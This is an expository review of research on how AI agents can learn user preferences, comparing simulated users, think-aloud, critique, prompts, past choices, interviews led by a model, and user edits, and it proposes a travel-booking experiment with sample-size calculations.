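Real users are slow and expensive to recruit, so researchers often have AI models play the users, judge the results, or both. Simulated users are poor judges of satisfaction because they express satisfaction too readily. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations between people and AI assistants with 1,856 in which a model played the user. The conversations covered trip planning, recipes, gifts and learning a skill.

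| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only positive feedback during the conversation | 25% | 99.6% |
| Gave no feedback | 72% | 0.3% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |
| Average length of a message, in tokens (short pieces of text) | 37 | 178 |
| Average rating of practical usefulness, out of 2 | 1.57 | 2.00 |

Some of the difference in ratings could have come from the assistants, because people talked to models from several companies while simulated users talked only to OpenAI's GPT models. But human reviewers who read the simulated conversations gave them an average of 1.82 for practical usefulness, so the simulated users were more generous than people rating the same conversations. Better instructions might make simulated users more critical, but in this study they gave the top score for usefulness 99.7% of the time, which leaves almost no room for a better specification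 to score higher than a worse one.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more elaborate automatic evaluation can fail to predict users' preferences. The paper's tool, MyScholarQA, reads a few papers chosen by a researcher, writes a profile of the researcher's interests, and suggests ways to tailor a report to those interests. An AI judge preferred the tailored suggestions to generic ones more than 91% of the time. But five real users in an early trial liked both kinds about equally, accepting roughly 60% of each. All five did prefer the tailored reports to the generic ones.

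In the main study, 21 computer scientists thought aloud for 90 minutes while using the tool with their own papers and questions. They were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. In the rest, the researchers found nine common problems that their automatic measures had missed. Overly narrow actions, for example, made up 44% of the problems with suggested actions. Some profiles also described a habit from one paper as a lasting trait.

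The researchers then tested whether AI judges could have caught these problems. They paired each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one chosen for its similar style. Always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time, and none of the four judges did significantly better. The test was hard, and the judges were ordinary models given six examples each, so a model trained for the purpose might do better. The result is still good evidence against replacing users with an off-the-shelf judge.

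Balepur and colleagues checked 31 papers on personalisation from a leading language-technology conference in 2025 and found that only two had tested their system on the people it was meant for. In their own study, participants explained their ratings aloud as they gave them, and explaining a preference can change it. The think-aloud was a good way to discover problems, but the 73% might have been different if participants had rated the tool in silence.

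### A direct test

None of these experiments compares agents built from different kinds of interview. An experiment that did could use real travellers and two interview methods, concurrent think-aloud and critique.

Each traveller would do two half-hour sessions, a week apart and in random order. In one they would think aloud while booking six trips, and in the other they would criticise logs of six different trips. One writer, following the same instructions each time, would turn each transcript into a specification of no more than 200 words. The researchers would then build two agents for each traveller from the same AI model, differing only in their specifications.

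A second group would book the same trips and read the same logs in silence. Because they would give no reports to build agents from, each of them would judge the two agents made for a randomly chosen person in the first group.

All the travellers would then see what both agents booked for several new trips. The bookings should have the same format and leave out the agents' explanations, and the researchers should label the agents A and B at random. A traveller who demanded a four-hour maximum in the critique might still recognise the agent that follows it, so the researchers could end by asking travellers in the first group to guess which agent came from which session. If many more than half guess correctly, the test wasn't really blind.

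The main question would be "Which of these agents would you rather have book your next trip?" Travellers would also rate each agent separately. On a different set of trips, they would choose flights themselves before seeing any agent's booking, which would give a match rate for each specification. These trips would be kept separate so that people don't favour an agent just because it matched a choice they had made a minute earlier.

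Four weeks later, everyone would judge the same two agents on more new trips, with the labels shuffled again. The dissatisfaction in the poster experiment appeared only weeks later, so a test that ended on the first day could favour the wrong method.

Suppose the travellers who gave the reports prefer the critique agent at first. The other results would help explain why.

| What else happens | Likely explanation |
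|---|---|
| Silent travellers prefer it just as often | Critique produces better rules for travellers in general |
| Silent travellers have no preference | Critique either captured something personal or changed what people wanted |
| The preference disappears after four weeks | The session probably changed what people wanted for a while |

The flights travellers choose for themselves can help with the second case. If people who gave reports now pay more to avoid layovers than the silent group does, the sessions probably changed their preferences. Similar averages in the two groups would not rule this out, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

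To measure outcomes, some travellers would have to take the trips. The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as a good outcome, for instance by adding the cost of any airport hotel to the fare. Later opinions of the bookings will also reflect luck. Hiding the outcome from some reviewers can help separate luck from the quality of the booking. To measure continued use, the researchers could let each traveller keep one agent after the test and check three months later whether they still use it.

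The researchers should also report how often the two agents make the same booking. If the bookings match on 80 trips out of 100, and travellers prefer the critique agent's booking on 60% of the other 20, the critique agent does better on 12 trips and worse on eight. That net gain of four trips in 100 may not justify a more expensive interview.

### How many travellers it would take

Suppose each traveller names one preferred agent. If the methods are equally good, about half will choose each agent. The number of travellers needed depends on p, the true share who prefer the better one:

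n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For p = 0.55, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.05, so n is about 780. For p = 0.60, the top is about 1.39 and the bottom is 0.10, so n is about 194. Halving the gap between p and 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of people needed. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* had 21 participants in its main study, which is plenty for discovering problems but far too few for a comparison like this.

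These figures count only people who state a preference and finish the test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, up to a fifth of comparisons ended in ties. If a fifth of travellers have no preference and 30% don't return after four weeks, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,390 people to detect a 55% preference at the second judgement, or about 350 to detect 60%.

Having each traveller judge several trips separately helps, but one person's judgements aren't independent. Someone who dislikes layovers, for example, will tend to favour the same agent every time. If judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, five of them provide only as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2.3, independent ones. Detecting a 55% preference would then take about 340 travellers with five judgements each, before allowing for ties and dropouts.

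The silent group also raises the cost of the study, because the researchers would need about 390 people in each group to detect a difference between 60% of the reporting group and 50% of the silent group preferring the critique agent. They also have to choose their main measure in advance, because testing four measures at two points in time gives eight chances of a false positive. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 34%.

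### Why real relationships look weak

The researchers might also ask whether travellers with higher match rates are more satisfied. Both measures contain noise. A match rate based on a few trips depends partly on which trips came up, and a rating depends partly on the traveller's mood. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't noise. Noise shrinks a correlation as follows:

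observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the match rate and 0.5 for the rating. The observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or 0.35. A designer seeing this might conclude that matching people's choices hardly affects satisfaction, when the real relationship is fairly strong. The study would also need about 60 people to detect the weaker correlation, but only about 20 to detect the stronger one.

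The same thing may have happened with the star ratings in the OpenHands study. If the reliabilities there were also 0.7 and 0.5, the correlation of 0.29 between predicted and real ratings would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.49. Nobody measured those reliabilities, so this is only an illustration, and the true relationship may simply be weak.

Researchers can check how noisy the ratings are by having some travellers rate the same bookings twice, a few days apart. If the ratings are noisy, averaging several for each person will help. The average of four ratings, each with a reliability of 0.5, has a reliability of 0.8 if their errors are independent. This would raise the observed correlation in the example from 0.35 to 0.45.

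## Which methods best predict what users will choose

Most comparisons of elicitation methods measure how well each method predicts choices, because choices are easier to check than satisfaction. But the experiments differ in what the agent has to predict, from a choice between two lotteries to the next message in a chat, so a method that does well in one experiment may do badly in another.

### Past choices and written prompts

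Ellis and Huang directly compared how well people's choices and prompts predict their later choices. They had 267 American adults make 13 choices, each between two lotteries, such as a sure sum and an 80% chance of a larger one. Participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their earlier choices while writing. They then made 13 new, similar choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents. Their bonus could depend on a lottery that an agent had picked, so they had a reason to write useful prompts.

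The agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.5, but each had different information about the participant.

| Information the agent had | New choices predicted | Average out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% | 8.5 |
| The prompt the person wrote | 71% | 9.2 |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% | 9.5 |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% | 9.6 |

The advantage of choices over prompts is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, at about 0.4 of a choice per person. This comparison is fairer than the email-drafting study's because the agents had to predict new choices.

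There may be little room to improve on 74%. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% of the new ones. Any agent's accuracy is also limited by how often these participants would have repeated their own choices, which we don't know.

An agent that saw only two past choices could do as well as the written prompts if both choices came from the harder questions. Choices between lotteries where one was plainly better raised the match rate to only 68%, because nearly everybody makes the same choice. Similarly, an agent learns something about a traveller who pays £120 more to avoid 12 hours of waiting, but nothing about one who picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights.

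### Why the difficulty lies in people's writing

Prompts written by Claude suggest that words can convey nearly everything useful in a person's choices, and that people's own prompts did worse because they left some of it out. Claude saw a participant's 13 choices and the same instructions the participant had received, and described the person's preferences in words. Another agent, which saw only that description, predicted 73% of the new choices. This was significantly better than the agents with human prompts and statistically indistinguishable from those with the choices themselves.

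Participants' prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. Participants used words like "highest" and "chance" more often, while Claude more often used "expected" and "value" (expected value is the average payout). Some of the difference may be effort rather than ability, since participants only had to stay on the writing page for a minute.

An AI model won't necessarily write a better prompt than its user. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote led to a match rate of 71%, no better than the prompts people wrote themselves. GPT-5.4 reached 74% with Claude's prompts, so the weakness was in its own prompts.

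The experiment may also have overstated how well prompts predict choices in real life. Everyone wrote a prompt before making the new choices, and people who have just stated a rule may follow it for a while, as the students who explained their taste in posters did. A group that made both sets of choices without writing anything would show whether this happened.

However, using the match rate means counting every later choice as what the person really wants, so prompts score lower when people break their own rules. Some of the questions tested for a well-known inconsistency. A person might choose a sure sum over an 80% chance of a larger one, then prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. Under the standard theory of rational choice, dividing both chances by four should make no difference. Among people who showed no such inconsistencies, prompts and choices predicted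 about equally well. Each additional inconsistency, up to four, lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for prompts and 2.6 points for choices.

Ellis and Huang suggest that inconsistent people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But some of them may have failed to follow a rule they believed in, and they might be happier with an agent that followed it for them. The match rate can't distinguish these cases.

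### Choosing between the two agents

Participants also decided whether an agent should act on their choices or on their prompt. The agent using choices predicted better for 46% of people, the agent using prompts predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56% of people picked the agent that did better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the poor picks came mainly from wrong expectations.

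This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems. The two agents made different predictions on only 25% of questions, or about three of the 13 for each person, so luck often decided which agent was right more often. If the agent that suits a person better is right in 60% of disagreements in the long run, it will be right in at least two out of three about 65% of the time. Even somebody who knew which agent suited them would therefore seem to pick the worse one in about a third of cases.

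An agent given both kinds of information still has to decide which should count for more. When the prompt and the choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%, even though the choices were slightly more accurate. Given the 25% disagreement rate and the three-point gap, the choices must have been right in about 56 of every 100 disagreements and the prompts in the other 44. Ellis and Huang link Claude's behaviour to Anthropic's training methods, which is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

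A designer should tell the agent what to do when what a traveller has written conflicts with their past bookings. A limit such as a spending cap should override the bookings. If the traveller has only written "I usually prefer cheap flights", the bookings are probably the better guide.

### How far lotteries resemble flights or code

A choice between lotteries depends mostly on how much risk a person will accept, which is why two choices can reveal so much. The flights in Lin and colleagues' booking game had eight features, which means seven separate trade-offs even if no two features interact. Two choices can't determine seven trade-offs, and in PRISM even the ratings from about six conversations were too few.

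Ellis and Huang introduce their paper with a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover. The case is hard because the traveller forgot to mention a feature. The experiment doesn't test this, since participants could see every prize and probability, along with summary figures such as the average payment. Past choices might not have helped the traveller either. If none of their last 13 trips offered a long layover, the agent would have had no evidence about layovers, whereas one sentence in a prompt could have settled the matter.

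Programming resembles the lottery experiment even less. Developers rarely choose between two finished versions of the same program, and they may accept an agent's code in a hurry or without reading it. What they want also changes from one project to the next, so a written rule such as "don't add new libraries to this project" would probably be more useful than a long record of what they accepted elsewhere. The lottery experiment is good evidence that people write incomplete prompts, but the three-point advantage for choices may not carry over to these tasks.

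### Adding think-aloud to choices

*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether think-aloud improves predictions when some of a person's choices are already known. The data came from 72 people who each made 19 choices between lotteries and put their reasoning into words before each one. For each person, an AI model wrote short programs that predicted choices from the prizes and odds. The model was given either some of the person's choices alone or those choices together with the think-aloud. The researchers then scored the programs on ten other choices.

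Programs written with the think-aloud fitted those ten choices better on average (p = 0.001), which is direct evidence that think-aloud contains useful information that choices lack. However, the fit was better for only 43 of the 72 people, a split that could easily arise by chance, so much of the average improvement must come from people for whom think-aloud improved the fit greatly.

The ten choices were also not a strict test on new tasks, because the AI model kept improving whichever program had scored best on them, and Xie and colleagues reported the best of ten attempts. Both kinds of program had this advantage, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The scores combine accuracy with a penalty for complicated programs, so we can't convert them into a match rate to compare with the 74% in the previous experiment. Everyone also put their reasoning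 into words before every choice, so the programs predict choices made that way, which may differ from the choices people make in silence.

Asking people for occasional explanations while they shop has helped much less. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 51 people using Amazon over four weeks, with a browser extension that sometimes asked why they had just done something. Four AI models then tried to predict each shopper's exact next action, such as which button they would click. Including the shoppers' earlier reasons raised accuracy by 0.8 and 0.7 percentage points for two of the models and lowered it by 0.2 and 0.5 points for the others. The best model was right 22% of the time.

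The results are too mixed to support the paper's conclusion that removing the reasons consistently makes most models worse. They also don't show that reasons are useless, because the cleaned data contained only 207 reasons for 5,856 actions, so the models usually had very few reasons to use. A designer could collect more by asking shoppers more often, but this would interrupt their shopping and might change what they do.

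### Written thoughts and the next message

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected many more thoughts by having people write them down during conversations with a chatbot. The 1,058 participants had ten minutes for each of two everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. They could write their reasons for each message next to it, and their reactions next to the chatbot's answers. The chatbot didn't see these notes. Participants wrote 10,174 thoughts in all.

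The reactions in users' thoughts showed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while their messages showed only 450. An analyst who read only the messages would have missed more than half of these cases.

Three AI models then tried to predict each user's next message, with and without the thoughts written about the conversation so far. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the real message. Access to the thoughts raised the average score from 21.6 to 30.6. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 14.2 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 6.8, and GPT-5.4 by 6.0.

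A gain of nine points is substantial, but the prediction is very short-term, because each reaction comes immediately before the message that the model has to predict. Someone planning a work trip who writes that the answer "ignores the conference" will quite likely mention the conference next. The gain doesn't show that this reaction would help an agent plan the same person's holiday six months later, which a specification would have to do.

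Participants may have written some of the thoughts after sending the message. They could add thoughts at any time, including after the ten minutes were up, so a few reactions might come from people who already knew what they had said next. The dataset includes the time of each thought, so researchers could exclude the late ones and check whether the gain remains.

Predicting the next message is also different from finding out what the user wants. One participant, who hoped to learn the piano, wrote down the thought that the chatbot used too many bullet points. Given this thought, Gemini predicted that the participant would ask for ordinary paragraphs, but the participant asked for advice about jazz and classical music instead. The thought made the prediction worse, but using fewer bullet points might well have pleased the participant.

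Jin and colleagues also used the thoughts to train a small AI model, Qwen3.5-4B. They took answers that users had disliked, had a model rewrite them in light of users' thoughts, and trained Qwen to prefer the rewritten answers. For comparison, they trained it on answers rewritten in light of users' next messages. They tested both trained models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general instructions, and adjusted the scores for style.

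| Training | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| None of this training | 22.5% |
| Rewrites based on messages in WildChat, another collection of conversations | 41.5% |
| Rewrites based on *ThoughtTrace* users' messages | 43.6% |
| Rewrites based on *ThoughtTrace* users' thoughts | 48.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training on rewritten answers of any kind. Thoughts added 4.5 points over messages, but they also yielded more than twice as many answers to rewrite, so we can't tell whether each thought was more useful or there were just more of them. The benchmark uses other tasks, so it doesn't measure whether the people who wrote the thoughts would be happier with the new model. A model can get better at those tasks without learning anything about what a particular person likes.

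Jin and colleagues don't describe a group that used the chatbot without writing down their thoughts. This matters because participants read in the instructions that the researchers would evaluate the quality of what they wrote. The researchers acknowledge that people may have simplified or exaggerated their preferences to make them easier to write down, and they call this kind of reactivity unavoidable. They may be right, but they could have measured some of it by having a few hundred people chat without annotating and comparing their messages with those of the people who annotated.

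### Letting a language model ask the questions

In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model interviews people about their preferences, choosing each question based on their earlier answers. People who write a prompt instead have to think of everything themselves. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested GATE with 388 people. Each person spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences by one method, then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgments.

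Participants judged whether they would like to read each of 16 articles, whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in each of 28 situations, or whether each of 54 strings of text looked like a valid email address. The interviewing model asked some participants open-ended questions, asked them yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge. Others wrote a prompt or, for articles only, labelled real examples.

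Open-ended questions did better than prompts for articles and email addresses, and about as well for moral judgements. For articles, they also did better than labelled examples. This seems to conflict with the lottery experiment, where choices had the advantage. The results probably differ because articles vary in many more ways than lotteries do. When somebody rejects an article about share prices, the rejection doesn't show whether they dislike finance, that newspaper or bad news, whereas an answer such as "I like science but not finance" applies to hundreds of articles.

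The main measure adds up, over the five minutes, the improvement in the probability that the model gives to the person's real answers, so it depends on speed as well as accuracy. A method that climbs steadily to a ten-point improvement in the first minute and then stops scores 45 point-minutes, while one that takes all five minutes to climb steadily to the same improvement scores 25, although the two final specifications are equally good. A designer whose agent will use the specification for a year should care more about the final result. The model's questions generally still did better on that measure, but the difference was not always significant.

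The probability can also rise without changing any prediction. If the model assigns a 60% chance that a person will like an article, and another answer raises this to 80%, the score improves, but the model would have recommended the article anyway. The gains may therefore be smaller when measured as a match rate.

The choice of model affected the results too. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o make the predictions from the same interviews, open-ended questions still worked clearly best for articles but fell behind for email addresses. They attribute this partly to noisy answers from participants. In their example, a participant answered "no" when asked if an address should contain a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". However, these answers are compatible if the participant thought a full stop was allowed but not required. GPT-4o seems to have misread the answer as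 a ban, a mistake a human interviewer could also make.

An interviewing model can also waste the person's time. When the researchers tried Mixtral, an open model, one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction and then got more than a dozen questions about it. When the participant eventually asked to talk about running, Mixtral asked how running might help people prepare for emergencies. But overall, people found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so.

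Li and colleagues conclude that the questions did not shift people's preferences, because people who had answered them said "yes" to each test case at about the same rate as people who had written prompts. This makes a large shift in one direction unlikely. But both groups had just spent several minutes explaining what they wanted, so comparing them can't show how either activity changed their preferences. Shifts in opposite directions would also cancel out in the group rates.

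A travel agent could use the same method to ask about layovers before the first booking. As in CoShop, though, questions alone may not be enough when travellers haven't formed their preferences yet.

### Learning from edits

Users also reveal preferences when they correct an agent's work, which requires no extra interview. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a mainly theoretical study, treats edits as three kinds of training signal. The user apparently prefers the edited version to the draft, the edited version is an example to imitate, and the amount of editing indicates how bad the draft was.

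Imitating the edited version is risky because people leave a lot of the draft alone. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* with 81 people, using kinds of writing where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. Each person wrote two pieces unaided and edited four AI-written drafts to sound more like themselves. The researchers then compared writing styles using software.

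Editing moved the drafts away from the AI's style and towards the person's own, but the edited drafts were still much closer to the AI's style than to the person's unaided writing. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than they resembled the person's unaided writing. Participants still judged that their edited drafts represented their style just as well as what they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit AI drafts for this kind of writing in future.

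People may have missed traces of the AI's style, or the software may have picked up features they didn't care about. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with people's own judgements. The software also had only two unaided pieces from each person, on different tasks, so it may have been comparing someone's wedding vows with their apology. This probably made the edited drafts look less like the person's own style than they were.

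When a user edits an agent's draft, the agent shouldn't treat the text left unchanged as something the user asked for. If it learns to imitate the edited drafts, it will mostly learn to write as it already does. Similarly, a traveller who changes the hotel in a proposed itinerary but leaves the flight may like the flight or may not have looked at it, so the change of hotel is much better evidence of what they want than the unchanged flight.

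Even users' edits can mislead an agent. Baumler and colleagues found that people corrected facts in about 31% of the drafts, and one person replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". An agent might wrongly conclude that this person always prefers WhatsApp. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps people plan events and write emails, tries to avoid such errors by having a model describe each edit together with its context. When it learns an email style, it ignores changes to content such as dates. If a user replaces "Best regards" with "Thanks" in a first email to Jack about his availability, the system records those details with the edit. The agent still has to work out whether the user would write "Thanks" to everybody or only to Jack.

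*TellOnce* (2026) applies a similar idea to corrections, including in travel planning. Its agents store only preferences that could apply to later tasks, then do new tasks without further help. This test is close to what a designer needs, but the users are simulated. They work from profiles that list their preferences, with conditions and exceptions, so they always know their own rules, which real travellers often don't.

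### Satisfaction on later tasks

No published study seems to have built agents from think-aloud or critique sessions and then measured how satisfied the same people were with those agents on later tasks. Some come close. *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) collected think-aloud data and satisfaction ratings from the same web searches, not from later tasks, and used them to study how useful documents were. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) scores chatbots by using people's earlier ratings and reasons for dissatisfaction to predict how they would rate new answers. Those people don't go on to use an agent built from their complaints.

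The closest evidence is a small experiment in *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026). In it, 19 people with computing or engineering backgrounds worked with an AI agent on three problems in a row and corrected it whenever it ignored their preferences. One version of the agent made notes after each problem and used them on the next, while the other kept no memory between problems. Participants used both versions, once for programming only and once for a mixture of writing, mathematics and programming, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

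| | First problem | Third problem |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, agent with notes | 3.42 | 3.89 |
| Programming, agent without notes | 3.79 | 2.63 |
| Mixed tasks, agent with notes | 3.63 | 4.26 |
| Mixed tasks, agent without notes | 3.37 | 2.53 |

By the third problem, people were much more satisfied with the agent that remembered their corrections than with the one that didn't. The gap came more from falling satisfaction with the second agent than from rising satisfaction with the first. In programming, the first agent's rating rose by 0.47 and the second's fell by 1.16. People evidently dislike repeating themselves, but this doesn't show that corrections produce a better specification than an interview or a prompt would.

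The researchers assigned most of the preferences, such as seeing pseudocode (a plain-language outline of a program) before the code, and told participants to insist on them. Participants could add their own, but the ratings mostly show how people felt about an agent that followed or forgot assigned rules. The survey also asked how well the agent had remembered their preferences before asking how satisfied they were, which may have widened the gap. The whole study took about an hour and a half, so "later" meant a few minutes later. Some participants noticed that the agent followed a preference less well from its notes than when they repeated it.

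In the *MemUse* (2026) sessions where users referred to something they had said before, satisfaction was correlated with whether the system made natural use of that information in its replies (0.29, p = 0.046), but not with how accurately it answered direct questions about the past (0.03). This is some evidence that remembering a preference isn't enough to satisfy users. However, the p-value implies only about 50 such sessions, and nobody randomly assigned users to good or bad replies, so the connection may not be causal. Still, checking that an agent can recite "no long layovers" doesn't test whether it will avoid booking one.

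### Comparison of the methods

The gains in this table are on different scales, so a larger number doesn't mean a better method. Only the first three rows come from the same people predicting the same choices.

| Method | Information used | Outcome predicted | Size of gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices (Ellis and Huang) | 13 lottery choices | 13 new lottery choices | From 65% to 74% | Lotteries have few features, all of them visible |
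| Written prompt (Ellis and Huang) | The person's own description | The same 13 choices | From 65% to 71% | People leave things out |
| AI-written prompt (Ellis and Huang) | A description of the 13 earlier choices | The same 13 choices | From 65% to 73% | Depends on which model writes it |
| Think-aloud added to choices (Xie and colleagues) | Some lottery choices and the reasoning before them | Ten other lottery choices | Better fit for 43 of 72 people | The ten choices also helped select the programs |
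| Occasional reasons (Wang, Lu and colleagues) | Shoppers' actions and a few explanations | Exact next action | Between −0.5 and +0.8 percentage points | Very few reasons |
| Written thoughts (Jin and colleagues) | Reasons and reactions during a chat | Next message | From 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100 for similarity | Very short-term, with no group that wrote no thoughts |
| Questions from a model (Li and colleagues) | Answers given in five minutes | Judgements of new test cases | Better than prompts on two subjects out of three | Smaller advantage in final accuracy |
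| Edits (Baumler and colleagues) | AI drafts and the changes people made | None; the study compared writing styles | Drafts moved towards the person's style but stayed closer to the AI's | Unchanged text may not be a preference |
| Remembered corrections (Mehri and colleagues) | Complaints during earlier problems | Satisfaction with the third problem | 1.3 to 1.7 points out of 5 above a forgetful agent | Researchers assigned most of the preferences |
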